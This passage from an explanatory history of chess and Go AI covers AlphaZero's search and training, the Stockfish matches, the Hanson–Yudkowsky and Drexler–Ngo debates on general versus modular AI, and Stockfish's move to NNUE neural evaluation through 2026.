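AlphaZero applied almost the same method as AlphaGo Zero to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but left out the parts that worked only for Go. For example, AlphaGo Zero had trained on rotated and mirrored copies of each position, which makes no sense in chess because pawns move in only one direction. AlphaZero also had to allow for draws.

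| Part of a classical chess engine | What AlphaZero uses |
|---|---|
| Hand-written evaluation | The network's estimate of the result, v |
| Rules for ordering moves | The network's move probabilities, p |
| Alpha-beta search | Monte Carlo tree search |
| Quiescence search, opening book and endgame databases | Nothing |
| Rules of the game | The same rules, supplied by programmers |

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of positions through many short simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position that the network hasn't evaluated yet. At every step, it picks the move with the highest value of

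Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, from the point of view of the player choosing. P is the probability the network assigned to the move before the search, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The total counts visits to all the moves in that position, and c controls how much the search explores.

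Suppose there are three legal moves, the search has made 100 visits, and c is 1.

| Move | P | N | Q | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 79 | 0.10 | 6/80 = 0.075 | 0.175 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.05 | 3/20 = 0.150 | 0.200 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | −0.30 | 1/3 = 0.333 | 0.033 |

Move A has the best average value (Q), but the search has already tried it 79 times, so the search tries B next. If B turns out well, its Q rises and it gets more visits; otherwise the search soon returns to A. Move C has a large bonus because the search has rarely tried it, but its poor results still keep it in last place.

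At the end of each simulation, the network evaluates the new position once. The search includes the result in the average for each move that led there. When the time is up, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

This is the kind of selective search Shannon preferred, but without hand-written rules for discarding moves. AlphaZero learns which moves are worth searching, and the formula lets the search correct the network's initial estimates. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) reported that AlphaZero searched about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish.

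The earlier preprint also suggests why Monte Carlo tree search suits neural networks. A network sometimes evaluates a single position very inaccurately. Minimax can carry that error back to the start of the search because it takes the highest or lowest evaluation at each step. Monte Carlo tree search averages the evaluations, so errors in different directions tend to cancel out.

### How AlphaZero learns

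AlphaZero starts with random weights and plays both sides of every game. During training it runs 800 simulations for each move. The share of visits that each move gets, written π, is usually a better guide to good play than the network's probabilities. In the example above, the network gave move A a probability of 0.60, while the search gave it 79 of 100 visits. The network then learns to predict π and the result of the game. This makes the next search stronger, which produces a better π for the network to learn from.

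Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures the error in predicting the result. z is the actual result for the player to move, again 1, 0 or −1, and v is the network's prediction. If the network predicts 0.2 and the player wins, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

The second term measures how far the network's probabilities are from the search's choices. For each move, it multiplies the search's share of visits by the logarithm of the network's probability, then adds up the results and reverses the sign. With the search's shares of 0.79, 0.19 and 0.02 and the network's probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the term is about 0.68. If the network matched the search exactly, the term would be 0.58, the lowest possible value for these shares.

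The last term adds up the squares of all the network's weights, θ, and multiplies the total by a small constant, c, which is different from the c in the search formula. The term discourages large weights, which makes the network less likely to fit accidental details of its training games.

AlphaZero trained on chess for about nine hours, playing 44 million games against itself, and overtook Stockfish after four hours. Training was this fast because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs, to generate the games. A single chip would have needed about five years. Shogi took 12 hours and, in the final *Science* version, Go took 13 days.

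### The matches against Stockfish

In the 2017 preprint, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28 and drawing 72. Doggers reported in *AlphaZero Chess* that the result had shocked the chess world. He wrote that AlphaZero had trained for only four hours, but the version that played the match had completed the full nine hours of training.

Stockfish's supporters objected to the conditions. Tord Romstad, one of its original authors, called the results "not particularly meaningful" in a statement that Pineta copied to a chess forum under the title *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. Both programs had a fixed one minute for each move, so Stockfish could not use its ability to recognise critical moments and spend more time on them, which its developers had worked hard on.

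Romstad also criticised Stockfish's settings, which gave its transposition table only one gigabyte of memory. At 70 million positions per second, Stockfish would search 4.2 billion positions in a minute, leaving about a quarter of a byte to store each one. Other critics complained that AlphaZero had much more powerful hardware.

DeepMind ran a new match for the 2018 paper. ChessBase's *Full AlphaZero paper is published* (2018) describes the new settings, which included endgame databases for Stockfish.

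| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's transposition table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |
| Approximate Elo lead | 100 | 52 |

AlphaZero still won clearly, but by a smaller margin. Stockfish's better conditions may explain part of the difference. More thinking time may also have produced more draws, which would bring the score closer to 50% even if the old conditions had been fair.

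In further matches that addressed other objections, AlphaZero beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. It also beat Stockfish in games that started from a set of tournament opening positions. The hardware is harder to compare because Stockfish couldn't use AlphaZero's four TPUs, and AlphaZero's design suited them. But AlphaZero also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, so a moderate hardware advantage is unlikely to explain the result.

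AlphaZero also won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo, a champion program, and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. The Go result is notable because AlphaZero trained without the rotated and mirrored positions that gave AlphaGo Zero eight times as much training data.

### One method, three separate networks

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) call AlphaZero "a single system" that taught itself three games. This is true of the training method, but the researchers trained a separate program for each game, starting from random weights each time, so nothing learned about chess could help with shogi.

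The chess and Go networks have different inputs and outputs. The chess network takes 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers and gives probabilities for 4,672 possible moves. The Go network takes 17 grids of 19 × 19 numbers and gives probabilities for 362. A chess network could play Go only after someone changed its input and output layers and retrained it.

AlphaZero is therefore a general method rather than a general system, but still a large advance on Deep Blue. To learn shogi, it needed only the rules, a suitable way to represent the board and another training run. Most of the settings were the same for chess, shogi and Go.

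People still designed the search, chose how to represent the board and set a maximum length for games. They also gave the program a perfect simulator of each game, which supplied the legal moves, the position each move led to and who had won. DeepMind's researchers suggested that the method might work for any game in which both players can see everything. Many real tasks lack exact rules or a clear winner, and a program can't practise them millions of times in a perfect simulation.

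MuZero, a later DeepMind system, removed one of these requirements, the simulator used for search. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the program learns its own model of how a game works and searches with that. One part of its network turns the current position into a list of numbers, another predicts how a move will change those numbers, and a third estimates the best moves and the likely result. The numbers don't have to describe the whole board, only what the program needs to choose well. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and also learned Atari video games, for which AlphaZero's method would have needed a simulator. It still used a hand-designed tree search, and a separate network was trained for each game.

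## The dispute over many parts or one learner, 1986 to 2019

DeepMind made its Go program stronger by merging two of the program's networks and no longer training it on human games. Some people took this as a sign that general intelligence will come from one simple learning system. Others had long expected general intelligence to need many different parts, and doubted that results from a board game could show otherwise.

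### Minsky's agents and Newell's rules

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, gave the best-known version of the many-parts view in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He described the mind as a large collection of small agents, each doing something too simple to need intelligence. When a child builds a tower of blocks, for example, an agent called Builder switches on three others, which choose a place for the tower, add blocks and decide when it is tall enough. The agent that adds blocks relies on simpler agents that find a block, pick it up and put it in place.

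Minsky was describing a combination of parts, because no agent could build a tower alone. He also suggested how a mind might settle conflicts between them. If one agent works to build the tower and another works to knock it down, their conflict weakens Play, the agent above them, until Eat or Sleep takes over. But the book doesn't contain a program that combines all the agents, and it leaves open how they would organise themselves for a task nobody had planned for.

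Allen Newell, who had co-written a chess program in the 1950s, approached the problem from psychology. In a 1973 paper, *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, he complained that psychologists explained one small effect at a time and that these explanations never combined into an account of the whole mind. He wanted complete models, including single programs that could do many different tasks. In the 1980s he worked on such a program, Soar, with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom.

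Soar stores its long-term knowledge as if-then rules. At each step, it uses the rules that fit the situation to propose and compare possible actions. If this doesn't single out one action, Soar treats the choice as a new problem and works on it with the same rules. It then stores the answer as another rule, so that next time it can act immediately.

Soar has only a few mechanisms, but it may need thousands of rules, and programmers had to write the first ones for each domain. A system with a simple design can therefore still depend on a large amount of knowledge. The next stage of the dispute was largely about whether the design or the knowledge matters more.

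### The 2008 debate

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts whether an AI could improve itself so quickly, within weeks or even hours, that it left the rest of the world behind. The posts were later published with other material as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They called this rapid self-improvement "foom", and Yudkowsky expected it to happen one day. To argue about it, they had to say what they thought capability consists of.

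Hanson cited Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could build computer tools, use them to build better tools, and so on. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, long before they were widely known. If a few key insights were enough, the team should have advanced much faster than everyone else. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

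He likewise expected an AI to be powerful mainly because of its accumulated content, meaning everything it knew and every tool it could use. He expected much of this content to come from other developers. He therefore saw promise in Cyc, a project in which people entered millions of facts by hand.

Yudkowsky compared humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are about four times larger, but he attributed most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. He argued that if a few design changes let humans do science and build cities, a few insights might be enough for AI too. He put the number at about ten, and thought only one or two might be really important. Hanson replied that humans had gained the ability to pass on culture, which would be a one-time advantage, and that most of their power came from what they had accumulated since.

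Yudkowsky's view of chess engines had something in common with Dreyfus's. He thought a program like Deep Blue could beat people at chess in its own specialised way, but that a program couldn't match people at biological research without a whole mind that could also learn many other jobs. He also thought Deep Blue understood chess in a way that Cyc didn't understand the world. His test was to replace every English name in a program with a meaningless symbol and see what still worked. Deep Blue would play exactly as before. In Cyc, the symbol for "engineer" would be connected only to other symbols, and he argued that almost nothing would be left.

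### What AlphaGo Zero was evidence for

Yudkowsky returned to the debate in a 2017 essay for MIRI, the research institute where he worked. His argument can be reconstructed in four steps.

1. If capability comes mostly from accumulated knowledge and from components made by many companies, a very strong program should need a lot of both.
2. People had accumulated knowledge of Go for centuries. AlphaGo Zero used none of it and was stronger than the version that had started from human games.
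3. One laboratory built AlphaGo Zero, with a single network and mostly existing techniques. Go programs had gone from no real chance against professionals to far above them in about two years.
4. Accumulated knowledge and specialised components therefore matter less than Hanson thought, and architecture matters more.

The first step is weak because Hanson's claim was about systems with abilities as broad as a whole economy's, and it doesn't follow that a program for one game must need a lot of knowledge or many parts. The second step is sound. The third is mostly right, although AlphaGo Zero still needed a hand-designed search, a programmed copy of the rules and Google's special chips.

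Hanson's reply can be set out in the same way.

1. Computer science has long produced simple tools that beat people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists and fit statistical trends far better than humans do.
2. These tools have never been enough for broad systems. Programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, and managing the combination is usually the hard part.
3. AlphaGo Zero is one more tool of this kind.
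4. It therefore tells us very little about how many parts a general system needs.

Hanson was right that one game is a narrow test, but his third step understates how general the new tool was. A sorting program can only sort, whereas within two months AlphaGo Zero's method had learned chess and shogi with few changes, though each game had previously needed its own carefully built evaluation function. A reader objected similarly at the time that some of the combining programmers used to do by hand now happened inside the network.

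The reply could also be used to explain away any result, because every system that falls short of full generality can be called a narrow tool. Another reader, however, suggested two kinds of evidence that would support Yudkowsky's view: a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, or a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson agreed that this was the most relevant sort of evidence, but said that most of what we know so far about broad systems suggests that they're complicated.

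Yudkowsky also stressed speed, since AlphaGo Zero had needed three days to overtake centuries of human study. The comparison depends on whether one counts the games of a single player or of all humanity. One commenter on a copy of the MIRI essay estimated that a serious player might play 44,000 games in a lifetime, and that humanity had played about 5 trillion. By those estimates, AlphaGo Zero's roughly 5 million games are a millionth of humanity's total but over a hundred times what one person could play. Other commenters objected that people also learn from Go problems and from discussing games, so the number of games is a poor measure of their experience.

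### Whether chess and Go are representative

Both arguments depend on how much Go resembles other work. Chess and Go have several properties that make them unusually well suited to AlphaGo Zero's method, and most jobs lack at least some of those properties.

| Chess and Go | A lawyer's or manager's work |
|---|---|
| The rules are complete and never change | Many rules are vague, unwritten or open to dispute |
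| Both players see the whole position | Important facts are missing, and other people may hide them |
| A computer can play millions of practice games | Practice is slow and expensive, and mistakes can hurt people |
| Every game has a clear result | Success has several parts, and people disagree about them |

Go also requires no outside knowledge, because the board and the rules contain everything a player needs to work out the best move. As another commenter pointed out, someone who has never been to China can learn facts about it only by hearing or reading what other people know. A program that discards human knowledge can rediscover good Go openings, but not the history of a company or the text of a law.

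Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this objection. He conceded that Go is a closed system but noted that humans still took centuries to learn to play it well. If the real world contains knowledge that AI can't absorb quickly, he wrote, Hanson's side should state that assumption explicitly and look for evidence against it. This is a fair demand, and the evidence since then has been mixed. Language models absorbed a large part of written human knowledge in a few months of training, but people had to write that knowledge down first.

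Games harder than Go offer a test closer to ordinary work. In StarCraft II, players can't see most of what their opponents are doing, and DeepMind's program began by imitating human games. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the debate, treats this imitation as slight evidence for Hanson and gives Dota 2 as a second example. The second example is wrong, because OpenAI's Dota 2 program started from random weights and learned by self-play. Its programmers did help it, though, by designing rewards for intermediate successes as well as for winning.

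It wasn't obvious that results in Go would carry over to chess. In the comments on the essay, a reader called gjm argued that a neural network should be less useful in chess. He said that you can learn much of what you need to know by counting the pieces, that tactics matter more than in Go, and that almost any legal move might turn out to be best, so a fast search should beat a slow, careful evaluation. He suspected that a chess program might play best with no neural network at all. Less than two months later, AlphaZero beat Stockfish.

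He replied with a rough calculation. AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much processing power, which is a little over 12 doublings. If each doubling were worth 20 Elo points to Stockfish, equal hardware would give it about 240 points, enough to score 80% against itself on the original hardware. AlphaZero had scored only 64% against Stockfish. The calculation assumes that Stockfish could use 5,000 times as much hardware efficiently, which is doubtful, but it shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of a better design from that of more computation.

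Chess and Go are therefore poor evidence about work that depends on other people's knowledge or has no clear measure of success. They're better evidence about tasks that a computer can check easily. Tests can check code, and proof-checking software can verify a formal proof, so a system can practise these tasks somewhat as AlphaZero practised chess.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, which trains programs through rewards for good results, used chess to support a wider argument. In *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay from March 2019, he argued that AI researchers keep making the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress eventually levels off. A simpler method that can use more computation then overtakes theirs, because computation keeps getting cheaper.

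Sutton's first example was chess. Many researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov with massive search. Some said that brute force wasn't a general strategy and wasn't how people played. Sutton thought Go had repeated the pattern twenty years later, with learning from self-play as well as search. He saw it again in speech recognition and computer vision, where learned statistical methods displaced programs built around human ideas of words, sounds and shapes. He concluded that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving as computation increases, and that researchers should build systems that can discover things instead of building in what people have already discovered.

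The chess example is less clear-cut than the essay suggests, because Deep Blue combined an enormous search with a great deal of chess knowledge chosen by people. AlphaZero is a better example, since it replaced almost all of that knowledge with learning.

Sutton's lesson also concerns who designs the parts, rather than how many there are. AlphaZero kept a search and a network as separate components, and both improved with more computation. Someone could accept everything in *The Bitter Lesson* and still expect general AI to consist of many learned specialists. The argument is a serious problem for Cyc and for Soar's hand-written rules, but much less of one for a system that learns both its parts and how to connect them.

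### General intelligence as a set of services

K. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a system of that kind in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He objected to the usual picture of advanced AI as a single agent with goals of its own. He described general intelligence as a growing collection of services, each performing a limited task, so no single system would need to do everything. One of these services would develop new ones when people asked for them.

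This resembles AlphaZero's training method, which produced a new specialist for each game. In Drexler's model, AI systems would gradually take over the researchers' part of this work, including choosing the design, collecting data and testing. The ability to learn new tasks would belong to the development process, and the finished services might not learn at all.

Drexler distinguished the breadth of a system's knowledge from the range of tasks it performs, since a limited task can still require broad knowledge. His main example was translation. A system with knowledge of history, psychology and engineering would produce better translations, but its job would still be to turn one text into another.

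The services also need a way to find the right specialist for a request. One of Drexler's suggestions was to represent tasks and services as lists of numbers, arranged so that each task's list is close to those of the services that suit it. This would work as a learned router, so a request that needs several services would still need something to divide the work and combine the results.

### Ngo's objections and the replies

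Many of the objections concerned this last step. Richard Ngo, who talked with Drexler several times before publishing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. For example, a model might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do. But he expected a unified system to outcompete the services eventually, for three main reasons.

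Ngo's first argument was that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his post, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. He objected only to modules whose jobs and connections people have to specify, or at least understand. End-to-end training, in which one process adjusts every part of a system towards the final result, was already beating hand-designed divisions of labour on much simpler tasks.

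The second was efficiency. People use mostly the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If a legal service and a medical service both need to read, reason and plan, it's wasteful to train those abilities twice. A shared system that could pick up new tasks quickly, as people do, without retraining would be better still. Ngo argued that such a system would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense.

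The third concerned the overseer, the service that assigns work to the others. To combine modules well for arbitrary new tasks, the overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to make long plans. The router and the hand-written chain in the introduction ran into the same difficulty. The whole system may be general, but much of its generality is in the overseer, and adding specialists doesn't explain where that generality came from.

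In his report, Drexler accepted that end-to-end training is powerful and expected services to use it, but he thought its scope was limited and that composing well-focused skills was the best way to get broad ability. He also argued that a single system doesn't remove complexity, because if a job involves distinct tasks, a network that does the whole job must recreate those divisions internally, where people can't see them.

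In a later discussion, a defender of the model argued that Drexler's view implies that one system that does every task isn't worth building, but that general components may still be. Google Translate, for example, had replaced specialised steps, such as analysing the grammar of each sentence, with an end-to-end network, but it still only translated. This answers part of Ngo's first objection, because each service can be a single learner internally, but it doesn't answer his second, about abilities that all the services share.

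Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into limited services as well. The disagreement would then be about whether such a divided system could compete with a unified one, and nobody could settle that by argument in 2019.

### The predictions made in 2019

A forum thread, *Background and questions*, asked what Drexler's model predicted for the next ten years that rival models didn't. The answers show how hard it was to find a measurable difference.

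One participant guessed that Drexler would give a 15% chance that AI research would move away from deep learning and reinforcement learning within ten years, and that MIRI would give perhaps 25%. Researchers in 2026 are still using both. If the field hasn't moved away from them when the ten years end in 2029, that outcome will be hardly any evidence for either view, since by these guesses Drexler would have put its probability at 85% and MIRI at 75%.

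Another participant made the claim that services would come first more precise, using a list of difficult jobs such as lawyer, doctor, engineer and chief executive. A job would count as automatable if a public AI service let an equally skilled person do it as well in less than a quarter of the time, or let someone with little training do it about as fast as a specialist used to. The participant predicted that over 75% of the jobs would be automatable within 75% of the time until someone built a single superhuman AI. If that AI took 20 years to build, over 75% of them would have to be automatable within 15.

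Someone objected that this could be unimpressive if the whole period were short. If it lasted two years, for example, services would lead by only six months. The prediction remains unresolved in 2026 because there is no agreed date for the arrival of a single superhuman system and nobody has tested the whole list of jobs.

The thread also contained a prediction that money would move to laboratories working on applications if general-purpose research stopped producing impressive progress and specialised applications became more profitable. The condition was never met. The GPT models made general-purpose research the most prominent part of the field, and investment followed.

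### How the dispute looks in 2026

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* goes through the claims of the original debate one by one and gives Hanson a slightly better record. Readers disputed the scoring, and one complained in the comments on another copy of the post that it credited Hanson with predictions he wouldn't have accepted. The claims that matter for combining specialists stand as follows in late 2026.

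| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is hand-entered knowledge, as in Cyc, promising? | No | Yes | The leading systems don't use it |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Mostly not | Yes, once designs become standard | Often, if the models have the same design |
| What matters more, algorithms or computing power? | Algorithms | Computing power and content | Better algorithms help, but the leading models need huge amounts of computing power |
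| Does AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Much less than people think | Yes | Not for chess or Go, but language models depend on it |

Hanson's success in predicting sharing between AI systems is particularly relevant to whether specialised systems can be combined. In 2008 AI researchers used many incompatible designs, and Yudkowsky thought that even two AIs with the same design would store their thoughts in effectively different languages. Most large models now use one design, the transformer, and engineers can average the weights of two models that descend from the same base. One commenter expected that engineers would be able to train one model on code and another on ordinary text, then combine them. The barrier Yudkowsky described remains between systems as different as a chess network and a language model.

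Both men were most surprised by how broad a single simple network could become. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, reread Yudkowsky's essay a few years later and wrote in a comment on the MIRI piece that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2020. They used a very simple, off-the-shelf design and a great deal of computation, and could do tasks after seeing only a few examples. GPT-3 was much better than GPT-2 mainly because it was bigger. Kokotajlo noted that it didn't beat the best specialised system at many tasks, but he would have bet on it against any other system across all the tasks together, without further training.

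Hanson had agreed that a record of systems gaining capability without gaining complexity would count as evidence, and this is close to one. It is also much better evidence than AlphaGo Zero, because translation, summarising and answering questions are different tasks and nobody built a separate part for each. In 2017 Hanson had written that, at past rates, AI might need centuries to reach human level across the economy, an estimate that now looks far too long.

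Yudkowsky later conceded that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had argued in 2008. But he thought reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own had been, because GPT-3 had a simpler architecture than he had argued for and generalised further. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* found no clear prediction in the debate that simple architectures would generalise widely. GPT-3 also got its breadth from a vast amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated content that Hanson had considered essential. Like Soar, it combined a few mechanisms with a great deal of knowledge, but it learned that knowledge from text rather than from hand-written rules.

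Drexler reviewed his report four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years*. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but acknowledged that language models showed how one general technology could provide many of them. In his view, this undercut his argument about the complexity of unified systems "significantly (but not decisively)". He still thought his model described AI development well, because developers adapt general models to particular jobs and connect them to other models and tools.

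*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, another review from the same period, explains the economics with invented figures. (CAIS stands for comprehensive AI services.) In its example, training a system from scratch for any one task costs $1 trillion, but a company can instead spend $999 billion on a general model and then adapt it to each task for $1 billion.

| Number of tasks | A separate system for each | One general model, then adapted |
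|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

This example puts numbers on Ngo's point about shared abilities. The first task costs the same either way, but after that the general model is far cheaper. Automation could therefore also arrive in one large step, rather than the many small ones Hanson expected. The real difference in cost is smaller, and each generation of models has been only somewhat more general than the last, so the step is less sudden than the example suggests.

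Specialised models still have a use under this arrangement. A large general model is expensive to run, so a company that needs only translations has a reason to adapt it and compress the result into a smaller model. Drexler expected broad ability to come from combining specialists, but developers now often start with a broad model and make specialists from it.

Readers of that review disagreed about how much of Drexler's picture still holds. In the comments on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, one argued that Drexler had described a modular world, in which companies combine AI services like software components, but that the field had instead produced a few laboratories with a few very large models. The reply was that a general model can still take a specialised role, as a broadly educated worker does in a company, and that people used GPT-4 as a service for limited tasks rather than as an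 agent with plans of its own. The first reader expected models to become more like agents, and by 2026 they have, with systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Many of those systems also call search engines, run code and hand parts of the work to other models, so that a general learner oversees the specialists.

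## Learned evaluation inside a hand-built search, 2018 to 2026

AlphaZero replaced both main parts of a classical engine, the hand-written evaluation and the alpha-beta search. Stockfish's developers kept their search and replaced only the evaluation, using a small neural network whose design came from computer shogi. Stockfish was still the strongest chess engine in 2026.

### A network that suits alpha-beta

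In early 2018 most of the strongest shogi programs evaluated a position by adding up learned weights for each arrangement of three pieces on the board. After a move, a program could update the previous total instead of recalculating it, which made evaluation very fast. But each arrangement had the same weight in every position, even if it helped in some and was useless in others.

A neural network can express this, and large networks had already worked in Go. Shogi programmers who tried large networks mostly needed graphics processors and evaluated positions in batches to save time, but alpha-beta works better with one evaluation at a time, because each result helps it decide which positions to skip.

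In *EUNN*, Nasu (2018) proposed a network that evaluates single positions quickly on an ordinary processor. He called it NNUE, the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network".

Each input represents a pair of facts, such as "my king is on e1 and my knight is on g1", and is 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. In the chess version, the king can be on any of 64 squares, and so can each of the ten other kinds of piece (five for each side). That makes 40,960 inputs for each player, as the blog post *NNUE* explains. At the start of a game, only 30 of each player's inputs are 1, one for every piece on the board except the two kings.

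The archived wiki page *Stockfish NNUE* gives the sizes of the layers in the first chess version. The weights follow from these sizes.

| Layer | Numbers in | Numbers out | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, applied to each player's inputs | 40,960 | 256 | 10,485,760 |
| Second, applied to both results together | 512 | 32 | 16,384 |
| Third | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Output | 32 | 1 | 32 |

The second layer always receives the 256 numbers for the player whose turn it is before the opponent's, so the evaluation can depend on whose turn it is. Between layers, the network replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. This limited range lets the program use small whole numbers, and an ordinary processor can add or multiply many of them with a single instruction.

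### The update after a knight move

More than 99% of the weights are in the first layer, but the engine rarely has to compute that layer from scratch. Each input has its own list of 256 weights. Because every input is 1 or 0, the layer's result is a fixed list of constants plus the lists for all the inputs that are 1. After a move, the engine can use

new result = old result − lists for inputs that became 0 + lists for inputs that became 1

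Suppose White's king is on e1 and White moves a knight from g1 to f3. The input for "king on e1, knight on g1" becomes 0, and the input for "king on e1, knight on f3" becomes 1. Nothing else changes in White's inputs. With invented weights and only three of the 256 numbers, the update looks like this:

| | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old result | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
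| Subtract the list for the knight on g1 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| Add the list for the knight on f3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| New result | 0.55 | 1.05 | −0.50 |
| Passed to the next layer | 0.55 | 1 | 0 |

At the start of a game, the engine would have to add 30 lists to compute this result from scratch, while the update needs one subtraction and one addition. The engine does the same for Black's inputs, which describe the knight in relation to Black's king, so the whole update takes four operations instead of 60. A capture needs one more subtraction for each player. When a king moves, the engine has to recompute that player's half, because all of that player's inputs include the king's square.

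The later layers don't have this shortcut, but they contain only 17,440 weights. Nasu chose the sizes so that a shogi program could search as many positions per second as it had with the old sum. This largely removed the objection that had held neural networks back since KnightCap, which was that a better evaluation would slow the search too much.

### Stockfish drops its hand-written evaluation

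Shogi programmers first used NNUE inside a search based on Stockfish's. In 2019 Hisayori Noda brought NNUE to chess by building it into Stockfish 10, partly to give something back to Stockfish's developers. Motohiro Isozaki, who wrote the shogi engine YaneuraOu, predicted that it could make Stockfish about 100 Elo points stronger. Programmers had to adapt the search for shogi and the evaluation design for chess, and the chess network needed its own training.

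The official version of Stockfish added NNUE in August 2020. Its network had learned from millions of positions, using evaluations from moderately deep searches as the right answers, so it could estimate immediately what a search would have taken longer to work out. Stockfish's developers tested it against the hand-written evaluation. They measured a gain of 93 points over 60,000 fast games and 89 points over 40,000 games with twice as much time and eight processor threads, which was close to Isozaki's prediction.

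At first users had to switch the network on. Stockfish 12 made it the default a month later, and the developers reported that this version won at least ten times as many game pairs against Stockfish 11 as it lost. A game pair is two games from the same opening, with the engines swapping colours. The developers had also retuned the rest of the engine to work with the network, so not all of this gain came from the evaluation.

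Stockfish 12 still contained the hand-written evaluation, so for the next few years the engine had two components that did the same job. By 2023 it used the older one only when one side was so far ahead in pieces that a quick, rough evaluation was good enough.

Stockfish's developers removed its classical evaluation in July 2023 and explained why in a note that Next Chess Move reproduces as *Remove classical evaluation*. It made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code. They had hoped it might supply further inputs for the network or ideas for the search, but this "did not materialize". In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered Stockfish's rating by between 1.7 and 2.4 Elo points. They considered it probably the best evaluation of its kind, but no longer worth maintaining.

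Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without handcrafted evaluation, and was up to 27 Elo points stronger than its predecessor. Some later descriptions are out of date. For example, *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17 as an engine with handcrafted evaluation functions supported by a neural network.

The developers had suggested that removing the old code might encourage someone to build a faster, less accurate network for some positions. Stockfish 16.1 included such a network to evaluate easily decided positions. Stockfish 19 dropped this network too, because it had performed poorly in some positions and a single good evaluator had made it unnecessary.

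### Designers choose new inputs

NNUE still relied on human knowledge, because people chose the networks' inputs. Lombardo (2024), in *Feature set analysis for chess NNUE networks*, wrote that these networks had displaced complex hand-written functions "without the need of human knowledge", but a year later Stockfish's developers added a large set of inputs that described chess in more human terms.

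*Update NNUE architecture to SFNNv10 with Threat Inputs and net nn-49c1193b131c.nnue* (sscg13, 2025) adds inputs called threats, each representing a piece on a particular square attacking another piece on a particular square. It credits earlier work on the engines Monty, Yukari and PlentyChess, and describes more than half a year of effort by many contributors. One long test on ARM processors measured a gain of about 14 Elo points.

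The original inputs already contained the same information, since the positions of the pieces determine what they attack. But a small network has to use some of its few layers to work out the attacks, so supplying them as inputs leaves more layers for other things. Matthew Lai had given Giraffe's network maps of attacked and defended squares ten years earlier.

Stockfish 18, released in 2026, included the threat inputs and was up to 46 points stronger than Stockfish 17. Stockfish 19 followed in September 2026 and gained up to another 44 points. Its developers removed redundant threat inputs, which made the program smaller, and added inputs that describe pairs of pawns. They were still choosing which facts about the position to give the network and testing those choices in games.

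| Change to Stockfish | Measured effect in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Neural network added, 2020 | +93 and +89 |
| Hand-written evaluation removed, 2023 | About −2 |
| Threat inputs added, 2025 | About +14 in one test |
| Everything new in Stockfish 18 | Up to +46 |
| Everything new in Stockfish 19 | Up to +44 |

These numbers come from different tests, so adding them up would be misleading. The last two also include the effects of improvements to the search and the training.

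This history only partly fits Richard Sutton's *Bitter Lesson*. Learning replaced the values that programmers had assigned to features of the position, and those values were nearly worthless once the network was good. But human ideas about what the network should look at remained useful. Stockfish evaluates an enormous number of positions on ordinary processors, so its network has to stay small, and a small network probably benefits more from these ideas than a large one would.

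### Leela and a transformer without search

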